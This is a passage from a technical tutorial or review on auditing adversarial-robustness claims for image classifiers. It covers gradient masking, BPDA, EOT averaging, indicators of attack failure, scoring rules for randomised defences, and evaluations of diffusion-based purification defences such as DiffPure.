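|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89.0% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
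| FGSM | 78.0% | 52.0% | 41.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 71.0% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Black-box | 74.3% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The headline claim is impossible because the grey image limits robust accuracy to 10% at ε = 0.5. All four attacks in that column left accuracy above this limit, so none gives a usable estimate there.

The PGD results look plausible at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but not at the larger budgets. At 0.3, PGD does worse than both FGSM and the black-box attack, and at 0.5 it leaves more images correctly classified than at 0.3. Something in the attack probably stops working as the budget grows, possibly because of gradient masking.

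The 74.3% cannot be right as described, because 74.3% of 500 images is 371.5. It may be a typing error, an average over several runs or a result from a different set of images, and the authors should be able to say which.

Accuracy under random noise at 0.1 is one point higher than clean accuracy. This is the least worrying fault, because one point is only five images and noise will cause a few misclassified images to be classified correctly by chance. The evaluation should still count the unchanged image as one of the attacker's options, which brings the figure down to 88% or lower.

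The paper can claim at most 71% at ε = 0.1, 49% at 0.3 and 10% at 0.5. If the authors kept the results for each image, they could probably lower the first two figures without running another attack.

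## Finding out why an attack failed: gradients and optimisation

Impossible or badly ordered figures show that an attack failed, but not why. Finding the cause requires running the code and looking at what the attack did to individual images. Either the gradient pointed in a useless direction, or the gradient was usable but the search used it badly. It makes sense to check the gradient first, because extra search steps won't help if the gradient is useless.

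### How defences lose their gradients

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all relied on masked gradients, of three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because a component is not differentiable or the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, the encoding changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using BPDA, replacing each jump with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. This is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

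Defences that make random choices produce stochastic gradients. One such defence randomly switches off neurons, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back into it many times. The chain rule multiplies one factor per stage. If each factor is 0.5, fifty stages shrink the gradient about 10¹⁵ times, and if each is 2, they enlarge it by as much. PixelDefend rebuilds an image with a generative model before classifying it, and its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system partly for this reason. BPDA skips the long computation on the backward pass, and with it Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of an ordinarily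 trained classifier behind PixelDefend to 9%, against a claimed 46%. (Defences built on diffusion models, which also run a network many times over, have gradient errors of their own.)

One defence can have several of these problems. The defence that switches off neurons also divided by numbers very close to zero, which made its gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues corrected the calculation. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their claimed accuracy.

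### Five warning signs, and a defence that shows none

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. Four are familiar faults in reported figures: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%. Checking for the fifth requires running the model. If 100,000 or more random changes to an image produce an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is faulty.

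The original thermometer encoding paper already contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Researchers later began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how strong the noise should be, shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and one version with the noise kept 60.4%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network kept only 42.6%, about eight points less than the network without noise. Its remaining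 robustness probably came from the adversarial training.

Carlini and colleagues note that attacks which don't use gradients do badly against randomised models, which probably explains why the signs failed to reveal this. If the white-box attack is also weak, it can still outperform them, and the comparison looks healthy. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the list, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

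### Six indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (NeurIPS 2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues propose monitoring the attack while it runs. They define six indicators of failure, each with a repair. The first two are checked on only ten images before the main attack, and an alarm on any one image is enough reason to stop and make the repair.

The first indicator applies if the gradient is zero at every pixel or if computing it causes an error. Defensive distillation, an early defence, can produce zero gradients because it trains a network to be extremely confident. The attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. This gradient is the list of probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so it is exactly zero if the probabilities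 have rounded to 1 and 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by a little over 100. The repair is to compute the loss directly from the logits, or to use BPDA if a component has no gradient.

The second indicator looks for a loss that jumps about. It takes s = 100 random points within 0.001 of the image and compares their losses Lᵢ with the loss L₀ at the image:

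$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big)$$

An average change of 10% or more triggers the warning. The exact threshold matters little, because the two defences with unstable losses averaged 41% and 100%, while no other model in the main experiment averaged more than about 3%. The defence that averaged 41% was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer of the network. It is deterministic, but a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs it keeps. Averaging still repairs the attack if it is done over random nearby images instead of the defence's own random choices. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 nearby points.

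The main attack runs next, followed by three checks on how it behaved. The third indicator, "silent success", fires when the attack found an adversarial example during its search but returned a different image that the model classifies correctly. This happened on 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all. Returning those examples would by itself have cut the measured robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

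The fourth indicator measures whether the search had finished. Let M_t be the highest loss the attack has reached by step t of n. The indicator is the share of all progress that came in the last k = 10 steps:

$$D(x)=\frac{M_n-M_{n-k}}{M_n-M_0}$$

A share of 1% or more means the attack was still improving and needs more or larger steps. A ten-step attack cannot pass, because its last ten steps are the whole run and D is 1 if it made any progress.

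The fifth indicator applies when the attack ran on a simplified copy of the defence. It is met if an image fools the copy but not the full defence. A defence based on JPEG compression had this problem because its developers attacked the classifier without the compression. The fix is to attack all the components together, using BPDA where necessary, and to aim for a confident wrong answer instead of one that is only narrowly wrong.

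If the attack still fails, the sixth indicator tests it on ten images with no perturbation budget. If it fails even then, the search got stuck, often where the loss is flat. Fixing this means changing the quantity that the attack maximises, which requires thinking about how the defence works. For example, deep neural rejection adds a "rejected" class for suspicious inputs, and the original attack kept producing inputs that fell into that class. The repaired attack used a loss that avoided it.

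Another defence detects adversarial examples by measuring how the model's answer changes around an image. Its developers wrote their own PGD without the sign function, so each pixel moved by the step size multiplied by its gradient. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.0001, a pixel would move by one millionth per step. Restoring the sign function and increasing the steps from 50 to 100 broke the detector.

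Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations on 100 images each and then made the repairs:

| Defence | What the indicators found | Robust accuracy before | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No gradient; stuck without a budget | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss; silent success; unfinished; stuck without a budget | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss; silent success; unfinished | 32% | 0% |
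| Ensemble of diverse networks | Unfinished; stuck without a budget | 48% | 0% |
| Detector using local changes | Unfinished; failed to transfer; stuck without a budget | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with a layer that distorts gradients | No gradient; failed to transfer | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished; stuck without a budget | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired for an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

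They also ran AutoPGD with two different losses. Against defensive distillation, cross-entropy left 99% accuracy, while a loss based on differences between logits left 0%. Against the detector, cross-entropy left 3% and the logit-difference loss left 68%. Relying on a single loss is therefore unreliable, even in an attack that sets its own step size.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret than the rest. It fired for all six of the more recent defences that Pintor and colleagues examined, on between two and ten of the ten images. They call those evaluations unreliable, but they did not break the six defences. An attack that sometimes gets stuck even with no limit on perturbation size could probably be improved, but this doesn't show how far robust accuracy within the limit would fall. Pintor and colleagues also say that a defence isn't proven robust when none of the six indicators fires,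 since the indicators detect only known failures.

### The last-point bug

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD implementations of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. All four returned the last image PGD reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. PGD often steps back and forth across the boundary between two classes, so whether the last image is adversarial can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

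A related quirk is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. This is harmless when AutoAttack runs on the defence itself, but when it runs on a copy, it discards altered images that failed on the copy and might have fooled the real defence.

Foolbox 2.3 had an option that avoided the problem. Its documentation page, *Gradient-based attacks*, describes a `return_early` setting that stops a run as soon as it finds an adversarial example. The documentation for Foolbox 3.0.2 lists no such setting for its ℓ2 version of PGD. The list of faulty versions dates from 2022, and later releases may still have the bug.

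An auditor can test whether the installed version of the library discards successful attacks by fixing the random seed and running the attack for 1 step, then 2, and so on up to the full number, counting an image as broken if any run breaks it. If this gives a lower robust accuracy than the full run alone, the library is discarding successes. The lower figure is valid and can replace the original result.

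### A gradient that is correct and points the wrong way

The misleading gradient in Sabre's second release came from its imitation of rounding, `diff_round`. For rounding to one decimal place, it multiplies the pixel value x by 10 and computes

$$d=(1+e)\cdot 10x-\lfloor 10x\rfloor$$

where e is a small constant that the code calls `error_coefficient`, and the brackets mean rounding down. It subtracts d from 10x, adds 1 if d is at least 0.5, and divides by 10. The 10x terms nearly cancel, which leaves

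$$r(x)=\frac{\lfloor 10x\rfloor+s(x)-e\cdot 10x}{10}$$

where s(x) is the 0 or 1 from the test on d. Between jumps the first two terms are constant, so the slope of r is −e. If e were zero, this would be ordinary rounding, with no gradient. A positive e does provide a gradient, but with the wrong sign.

Suppose e = 0.01. Then the function behaves as follows:

| Pixel value x | Output r(x) |
|---|---|
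| 0.12 | 0.0988 |
| 0.14 | 0.0986 |
| 0.17 | 0.1983 |

Brightening the pixel from 0.12 to 0.14 darkens the output very slightly, but brightening it to 0.17 doubles the output. If a brighter output would raise the loss, the attack should brighten the pixel, but the gradient points towards darkening it. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it steps the wrong way even though the slope is small. Carlini calls this the most extreme gradient masking he has seen.

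A common way to check a gradient is a finite-difference test, which moves the input by a small amount h and measures the change:

$$\frac{r(x+h)-r(x)}{h}$$

At x = 0.14 with h = 0.001, the result is −0.01, the same slope the software returns, so the function passes. With h = 8/255, the attacker's budget on CIFAR-10, the pixel moves to 0.171 and the result is about +3.2, which has the opposite sign.

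Both tiny and large steps are therefore worth testing. A tiny step would have exposed the fault in Sabre's first release, where the BPDA wrapper supplied a gradient that wasn't the true derivative. The fault in the second release shows only with a step comparable to ε. For a whole model, the easiest large-step test is to move every pixel by some fraction of ε along the sign of its gradient, then by the same amount the other way, and see which raises the loss more. Even with a good gradient, the reverse step can raise the loss more on some images, because a large step may overshoot, but this shouldn't happen on most images. On Sabre's fourth release, ordinary PGD raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%, and reversing the steps cut it to 4%.

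### When BPDA helps and when it harms

BPDA helps when a component has no useful gradient and a smooth function gives roughly the same output. That function should replace only that component, and only on the backward pass, so the real component still runs on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Using it on both passes worked for Carlini on Sabre's third release because rounding pixels to eight levels left them close enough to their original values. Attacks with BPDA tend to need more steps because each step follows an approximate gradient.

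BPDA harms an attack when it replaces a gradient that was already good, as in Sabre's first release. Knowing whether a component is differentiable isn't enough to decide whether to use BPDA. `diff_round` was differentiable almost everywhere, but attacks on it badly needed BPDA, and Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA can improve the gradient of an ordinary differentiable network.

When it isn't obvious whether true gradients or BPDA will give the stronger attack, an evaluation can try both. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Against a defence that produces realistic reconstructions, PGD with true gradients was generally the best attack or close to it, but at the large budget of 16/255, BPDA with a neural network as the substitute sometimes did better. Another compression defence in the same study masked its gradients,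 and its accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. If an image counts as robust only when it survives both kinds of attack, evaluators don't have to guess which is stronger.

### Has the search finished?

Once the gradient passes its tests, the evaluator checks whether the attack ran for long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend two plots. The first shows the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should mostly move in the attacker's favour, and if it swings up and down, a smaller step size may help. The second plot shows the success rate against the number of steps, and the curve should level off. The evaluator then doubles the chosen number of steps and checks that the success rate stays the same. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least ten random starting points.

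For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks should converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one published case needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. It isn't reasonable for a threat model to cap the number of steps, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Multiplying the number of steps by the step size gives the furthest PGD can move a pixel, and in some evaluations this is less than the perturbation budget. In the original evaluation of the ensemble defence, as Pintor and colleagues reproduced it, the limit was 10 × 0.003 = 0.030, while the budget was 0.031. Sabre's first release had a milder version of the problem. With the BPDA wrapper removed, the original 7 steps left almost 5% accuracy on MNIST, and it took 100 steps to reach 0%.

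A flat curve can also mean that the attack never made any progress. If the gradient is zero, doubling the number of steps changes nothing, so the attack passes the convergence test. This is why Pintor and colleagues' fourth indicator did not trigger on defensive distillation.

The search may also be going in circles. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that when max-norm PGD fails to find an adversarial example, it often starts to revisit the same images. With a fixed step size, no momentum and no randomness, the next step depends only on the current image, so after one exact repeat the run will cycle forever. Stopping that run early saves computing time, but a different step size or starting point might still find an adversarial example.

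Convergence matters only for images that the model still classifies correctly. Once the model misclassifies an image, the loss on that image may keep rising for hundreds of steps without affecting robust accuracy.

### Recent cases

Masked gradients are still turning up, often in models that nobody designed to hide anything. Spiking neural networks are a good example. Their neurons add up incoming signals and send a spike, a 1, when the total passes a threshold, and otherwise send 0. The true gradient of this jump is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so both training and attacks replace it with a smooth bump, which amounts to BPDA in every neuron. One common choice is

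$$g(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\,\big[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]}$$

where u is the neuron's distance from its threshold and α sets how narrow the bump is. A narrow bump is closer to the real jump, but it passes almost nothing back from neurons far from their thresholds. For a neuron one unit away, the slope is 0.09 with α = 2 and only 0.02 with α = 10, and these small factors multiply from layer to layer.

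*Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested seven such substitutes and found that the choice greatly affected attack success, with no single substitute always the worst. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) says attacks commonly use whichever substitute the network was trained with, and instead tries several on each image until one works. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust α for every neuron and every image during the attack. This substantially raised attack success on networks with several kinds of adversarial training, and they conclude that the field has significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. Even with the better gradients, PGD and AutoPGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so Wang and colleagues also had to improve the search.

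Some spiking networks are trained by sending error signals back through random matrices instead of computing ordinary gradients. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) shows that an attack can fail if it uses those signals as its gradient. The remedy is to build a copy of the network, used only for the attack, that computes gradients in the usual way. The paper distinguishes this failure from the three classic kinds of gradient masking because it comes from reusing the training rule's signals in the attack.

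Limited numerical precision can be enough to mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked image classifiers for voting and found that some gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, which left the attack with zero gradients, much as in defensive distillation. On another network, AutoPGD's results did not change monotonically as the budget grew. The cause was limited floating-point precision, and a modified loss based on logits overcame it.

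Gradient masking can occur even with adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work that attributes overestimates of the robustness of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, to masking caused by certain training settings. It also concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across all kinds of models.

The same mistake also appears in privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct private training data from a finished model, and like PGD they follow gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had been using attacks with fixed methods and settings to test defences that alter those gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence with simple changes recovered substantially more private information.

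## Scoring defences that use randomness

A defence that makes random choices can classify an altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single test of that image partly measures luck. The gradient also changes from run to run. The evaluator must therefore decide how many random draws the attack averages over and how many wrong answers count as a break. Either decision can change the reported robust accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

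### Averaging the gradient

EOT tries to raise the average loss over all the random choices the defence might make. Write φ for the random part of the defence and φ₁ to φ_N for N independent draws of it. At each step, the attack replaces the ordinary gradient with

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(\phi_i(x)),y\big)$$

The random error in this average shrinks as 1/√N. Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, the error weakens the attack only when it flips that sign. Suppose the true average gradient at a pixel is 1, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, compared with 26% for the average of ten draws and 2% for the average of 100.

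Too few draws make the defence look stronger. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure, which adds noise to each image and then removes it. Twenty steps of PGD left 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found that the scatter of DiffPure's gradients on one image kept shrinking until about 64 draws, while earlier studies typically used 10 to 20. An evaluator can choose the number of draws, N, the same way as the number of steps, by doubling it until robust accuracy stops falling.

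Averaging may also fail in a way that extra draws don't fix. If brightening a pixel fools the model on half of the runs and darkening it fools the model on the other half, the two gradients largely cancel. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer* (NeurIPS 2024). Their attack, also called DiffHammer, estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight in the average.

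### Attacking with the noise fixed

Fixing the random seed helps show whether an attack failed because of the randomness or something else. The evaluator makes the defence repeat the same random choices, attacks this deterministic version, and scores the result with the same seed. If the attack still fails, the cause may be a faulty gradient or a poor search, and averaging over random choices won't fix either. If it succeeds, the evaluator restores the randomness and scores the same images on many fresh runs. Images that no longer fool the model were fitted to one set of random choices, and the attack needs expectation over transformation (EOT).

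Liu and colleagues did a version of this test on a DiffPure-style defence with a smaller diffusion model, telling the attacker some or all of the noise that the defence would use:

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the input at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during the cleaning steps | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The cleaning process therefore removes little of what the attacker added, and most of the robustness comes from the attacker not knowing the noise. The 16.80% is a diagnostic result that would describe the deployed defence only if attackers could learn the seed, so an evaluator who forgets to restore the randomness before the final scoring will report too low a figure.

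*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends always testing a deterministic version alongside a randomised defence, and leaving out the randomness where possible. Liu and colleagues are more favourable to randomness. In their experiment, the attacker knew the 128 possible noise draws, but a perturbation based on the average gradient still raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known draw. However, they used one-step FGSM, and an attack with more steps might still find a perturbation that works on most of the draws.

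### Three ways to count a wrong answer

Let x′ᵢ be the attacked version of image i, and f(x′ᵢ; ωᵢⱼ) the label the defence gives it on run j, where ω stands for the random choices. Scoring one run per image gives

$$R_{\text{one}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x'_i;\omega_{i1})=y_i]$$

Under the worst-of-N rule, the image counts as robust only if all N runs are correct:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{1\le j\le N}\mathbf 1[f(x'_i;\omega_{ij})=y_i]$$

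Under majority vote, the defence's answer is the most common label over K runs:

$$R_{\text{vote}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{mode}_{1\le j\le K} f(x'_i;\omega_{ij})=y_i\big]$$

If a defence misclassifies an attacked image on 10% of runs, the image has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of being scored as broken when one error in ten runs is enough. That chance falls to about 0.03% when the scoring rule requires a wrong majority among eleven runs, which takes at least six errors.

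| Error rate per run | At least one error in ten | Six or more errors in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 99% | 25% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Voting protects images that the defence usually gets right, but it can make matters worse for those it usually gets wrong.

Each rule suits a different deployment. One run suits a system that gives each attacker a single try. The worst of N suits a login page that locks after N attempts, where the attacker needs only one success. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often have no such limit, so an attacker can keep resubmitting the same message. Majority vote applies only if the deployed system runs the defence K times and votes, which takes more computing. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to clean one copy of an image, 6.5 for ten copies and 26.5 for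 128. If attackers can retry against a voting system, the evaluator should take the worst of several votes.

Running a defence once per image can't show how it would fare against repeated attempts. Suppose a test on 1,000 images finds 900 correct. If 100 images always fail and the rest never do, 900 would survive ten attempts. If every image fails 10% of the time, only about 350 would. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of survival over M attempts requires at least M runs per image. In their tests of DiffPure under attack, 46% of images had mixed results, and a single run overestimated survival over ten attempts by 17.9 points. If a paper publishes the number of correct runs out of, say, 100 for each image, readers can work out the score for any number of attempts up to 100.

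Clean accuracy should be scored by the same rule as robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that with no attack, DiffPure averaged 91.0% but scored 76.6% under worst of ten. Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy from one run next to robust accuracy from the worst of ten, so the gap between the two includes errors that the defence makes without an attacker.

### A lucky error during the search

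Stopping an attack at the first wrong answer can make a randomised model's score too high or too low. An attack on a deterministic model can stop there, because the model will give the same wrong answer to the same input next time.

Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack, even in its version for randomised defences, accepted an image as adversarial after one wrong answer. The defence classified many of these images correctly when it was run again, so the reported accuracy was too high. They changed AutoAttack to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one on which the defence was least accurate, which lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%.

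Measured robust accuracy comes out too low if the evaluator counts an error that occurred by chance during the attack. In their worst-of-ten tests, Kassis and colleagues check ten runs at every step for up to 100 steps, and count the image as broken at the first error. Suppose the defence makes an error on 0.1% of runs throughout. The chance of at least one error is 63% over 1,000 runs, but 1% over ten fresh runs on the final image. DiffHammer also scores every step and keeps the lowest result. This rule suits an attacker who can make up to 1,000 submissions, but for an attacker limited to ten, the score is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy. Scoring the chosen image again with fresh noise removes the problem.

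### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images a little at a time. Nie and colleagues used one to build DiffPure in 2022. The defence first adds noise to the input:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. On CIFAR-10, the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly five times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The diffusion model cleans the image in 100 small steps, most of which also add a little fresh noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's changes while leaving enough of the image for the model to restore it.

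GDMP, a later defence, cleans each CIFAR-10 image four times and pulls it towards the original input at every step to preserve its content. This pull is called guidance. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance.

Computing the gradient normally means storing the intermediate results of every network call until the calculation gets back to the input, so a hundred calls need about a hundred times as much memory as one. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory, vanishing or exploding gradients, and randomness as the reasons AutoAttack fails against these defences.

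Evaluators have worked around the memory limit in several ways. BPDA skips the cleaning steps when computing the gradient. The adjoint method, used in the DiffPure paper, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In Lee and Kim's surrogate method, the attacker cleans the image in fewer, larger steps and computes the exact gradient of this shorter process. Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which takes longer but should give the exact gradient of the full defence.

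Poor gradient approximations greatly inflated the scores. Lee and Kim measured 74.38% for DiffPure with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. GDMP scored 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack. The better gradients also showed that guidance made GDMP less robust. Under BPDA, it scored about 75% with or without guidance, but under the surrogate attack it scored 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the standard kind and 6.88% with another.

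### Faults in the exact gradients

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues report several ways earlier code broke this match or left out part of the gradient.

Some code probably used slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. The diffusion model takes the current time as an input because it needs to know how much noise to expect. A popular solver library, torchsde, stores the time in one number format, and checkpointing code that uses another accumulates rounding errors. On one test image with DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient. Because the library is widely used, Kassis and colleagues infer that several earlier projects had this fault.

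Other code drew new noise when it recomputed a step. This does little harm in plain DiffPure, because the noise is added and drops out of the derivative. It can matter in guided defences, where the guidance calculation may depend on the noise. Kassis and colleagues record the noise during the forward pass and replay it during the backward pass.

Guidance also creates extra routes from the input to the loss, since the defence uses the original image at every step. Earlier implementations differentiated only through the image being cleaned. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't track by default. In a test on one image with GDMP, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient. In MimicDiffusion, the guidance routes are the only ones, so an attack that ignores them has no useful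 gradient.

The fourth fault was in DiffHammer's own code, which misapplied the surrogate method. Lee and Kim use the same large steps to clean the image and to compute gradients. DiffHammer's code cleaned the image in small steps, then computed gradients for steps twice as large using the images saved from the small steps. In tests on one image with these settings, the error was again about as large as the correct gradient.

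An auditor can catch mismatched steps by saving the image after each step and checking that the recomputed image is identical. Kassis and colleagues did this for their own code. The check can't reveal a missing guidance route, because the images match whether or not the software follows that route.

### What lowered DiffPure's score

The published scores for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 come from setups that differ in several ways, including whether the classifier behind the purifier is WRN-28-10 or the larger WRN-70-16.

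| Evaluation | Attack | Classifier | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | WRN-28-10 | One run | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack before repair | WRN-28-10 | One run | 62.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | WRN-28-10 | One run | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | WRN-28-10 | One run | 48.05% |
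| Wang and colleagues | PGD | WRN-70-16 | Average of ten | 52.73% |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD | WRN-70-16 | Worst of ten | 31.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | WRN-70-16 | Worst of ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | WRN-70-16 | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

Correct gradients can't explain all of the 14-point fall from 62.11% to 48.05%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the fall to them because both figures come from one run per image, but Liu and colleagues had already shown that AutoAttack's stopping rule inflated the 62.11%, and their own gradients reached 48.93% with a longer PGD attack. Better gradients may have let the attack use less computation, because Kassis and colleagues needed only 1,280 gradients per image (10 steps with 128 draws each) instead of 4,000.

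The corrected gradients also did not beat the surrogate on this measure. Kassis and colleagues quote Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which would put their own 48.05% slightly ahead, but the quoted figure is Lee and Kim's average of 46.84% plus the standard deviation of 1.44 points. A direct comparison under majority vote gives better evidence for exact gradients, which left 39.45% accuracy against 43.75% for the surrogate, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

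The effect of stricter scoring is clearest in Wang and colleagues' results, because they applied two rules to the same PGD attack. Scoring by the worst of ten runs instead of their average lowered DiffPure's score from 52.73% to 31.05%, about 22 points. Kassis and colleagues report a similar drop on the same classifier, from 35.16% with one run per step to 17.19% with ten. The 48.05% in the table is for the smaller classifier, so it is not a suitable starting point for this comparison.

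Kassis and colleagues give the same two figures, 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP, for a different test with 20 attack steps and the worst of 20 final runs. Both matches could be a coincidence, but an auditor would ask whether one set of results ended up in both tables.

Correct gradients mattered more under the worst-of-ten rule. When Kassis and colleagues reran the DiffHammer attack with their own gradient code, DiffPure's score fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. The two studies used different test images, so the 12-point difference is approximate.

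### Further errors in the comparisons

Kassis and colleagues swap two of Wang and colleagues' PGD results, reporting 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP instead of the reverse. They also compare their worst-of-20 scores with Liu and colleagues' 56.25% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. Worst-of-20 scoring counts any error in 20 as a break, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using their 20 runs to select the strongest adversarial image. Their 40.97% also comes from an ordinary PGD attack, without the repaired AutoAttack. Part of the claimed improvements of 25 and 30 points therefore probably comes from the change in scoring rule.

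The dispute over the gradient dilemma is also less settled than *DiffBreak* suggests. Kassis and colleagues argue that, with correct gradients, DiffHammer's selective weighting adds nothing to ordinary averaging. On GDMP under majority vote, DiffHammer was the weaker attack, with 25.39% of images surviving against 16.8% for ordinary averaging. But on DiffPure under worst of ten, it was the stronger, with 10.16% surviving against 17.19%, or 26 images against 44. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random variation, but a gap of 18 images would be just over two standard errors even if no image had survived both attacks, and any overlap would make it more significant. DiffHammer may be better at finding occasional errors than at producing a wrong majority.

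The benefit of voting is uncertain too. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 35.16% with one run and 47.72% with a vote over 128 runs. Lee and Kim found that combining many runs improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. Lee and Kim scored only the finished image, whereas Kassis and colleagues' one-run figure counts an error at any step, so this stricter scoring may explain part of the apparent gain from voting.

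### MimicDiffusion and later defences

MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell the most. According to Kassis and colleagues, its developers reported 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when they included guidance gradients and scored the defence on the worst of 128 runs. Because they also changed the scoring, the two figures don't show how much of the 90-point fall came from the gradients.

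MimicDiffusion scored 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs, so the wrong label won on 74.22% of images. At most half of the runs were correct on each of those images, so average single-run accuracy was at most 25.78% plus half of 74.22%, or about 63%. At least 30 points of the fall must therefore come from the stronger attack, and probably far more, because the runs were probably not close to evenly split on many of those images.

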